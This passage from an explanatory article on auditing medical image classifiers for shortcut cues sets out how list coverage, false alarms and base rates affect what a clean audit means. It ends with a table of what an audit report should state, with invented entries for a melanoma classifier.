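| Shortcuts on the list | Models that pass but have a shortcut |
|---|---|
| 0% | 32% |
| 20% | 29% |
| 40% | 24% |
| 60% | 20% |
| 80% | 15% |
| 100% | 9% |

With a useless list, a model that passes is slightly more likely to have a shortcut than an unaudited one, because the false alarms remove only sound models. Improving the list helps more than improving the search. Detecting every listed shortcut would lower the 20% only to 16%, while extending the list to cover 90% of shortcuts, with the original search, would lower it to 12%.

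A longer list will probably also cause more false alarms. If the false-alarm rate rose from 10% to 19%, the 12% would become 13%, so a pass would be almost as informative. But developers would have to investigate 133 sound models instead of 70.

The risk that remains after a clean audit also depends on how common shortcuts are. If 60% of models had a shortcut, 46% of those that passed the original audit would still have one. Nobody knows what share of medical models have a shortcut, and it surely varies with how carefully developers collected the data. The share of shortcuts on the list is even harder to estimate, because it depends on artifacts that nobody has thought of.

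### What an audit report should state

A reader can't estimate any of these quantities from a bare "no shortcuts found". The table shows what an audit report could include, with invented entries for a melanoma classifier.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Query list | Every artifact, its wording or example pictures, and where the list came from | 40 artifacts, from published cases and a review of 500 training pictures |
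| Auditing data | The source, and how many pictures show each artifact in each diagnosis | 2,500 pictures from two clinics; 60 with rulers, 30 of them melanomas |
| Controls | Planted artifacts found and missed, and alarms in clean copies | Found 8 of 10; missed two kinds of blur; one alarm in 10 clean copies |
| Tests run | Layers, components and thresholds, and the results of insertion tests | 1,024 neurons in two layers; adding a ruler turned 3% of "other" predictions into melanoma |
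| Untested cues | Listed artifacts that the audit could not test, and why | Plasters (four pictures), scanner model and file compression (no records) |

The query list should include the labels as well as the artifacts. Adebayo and colleagues advise testing a concept against the label it is tied to, which for the plasters was "other".

Control results should include counts, because a miss rate estimated from a few planted artifacts is very uncertain. Finding eight of ten suggests a miss rate of 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 56%. If the eight found were all printed marks and the two missed were both blurs, the search provides almost no assurance about blur.

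Searching more components produces more false alarms. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out that the usual ways of validating features do not control the share of false discoveries when researchers test thousands of features at once. If an auditor checks 12,288 features against the word "ruler" and accepts any match that would occur by chance 5% of the time, about 614 features will pass even if none responds to rulers.

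The auditor should run insertion tests on every listed artifact that can be added convincingly, even if the search found no component for it. The auditor can then report the size of each effect instead of a yes or no.

The list of untested cues should also name whole categories that the methods handle badly, such as image processing and differences between hospitals. In the example, the auditor could test 37 of the 40 artifacts. The auditor can then report finding no evidence that the model relies on those 37, and a hospital that uses a different scanner will know that it still has to check for scanner effects itself.
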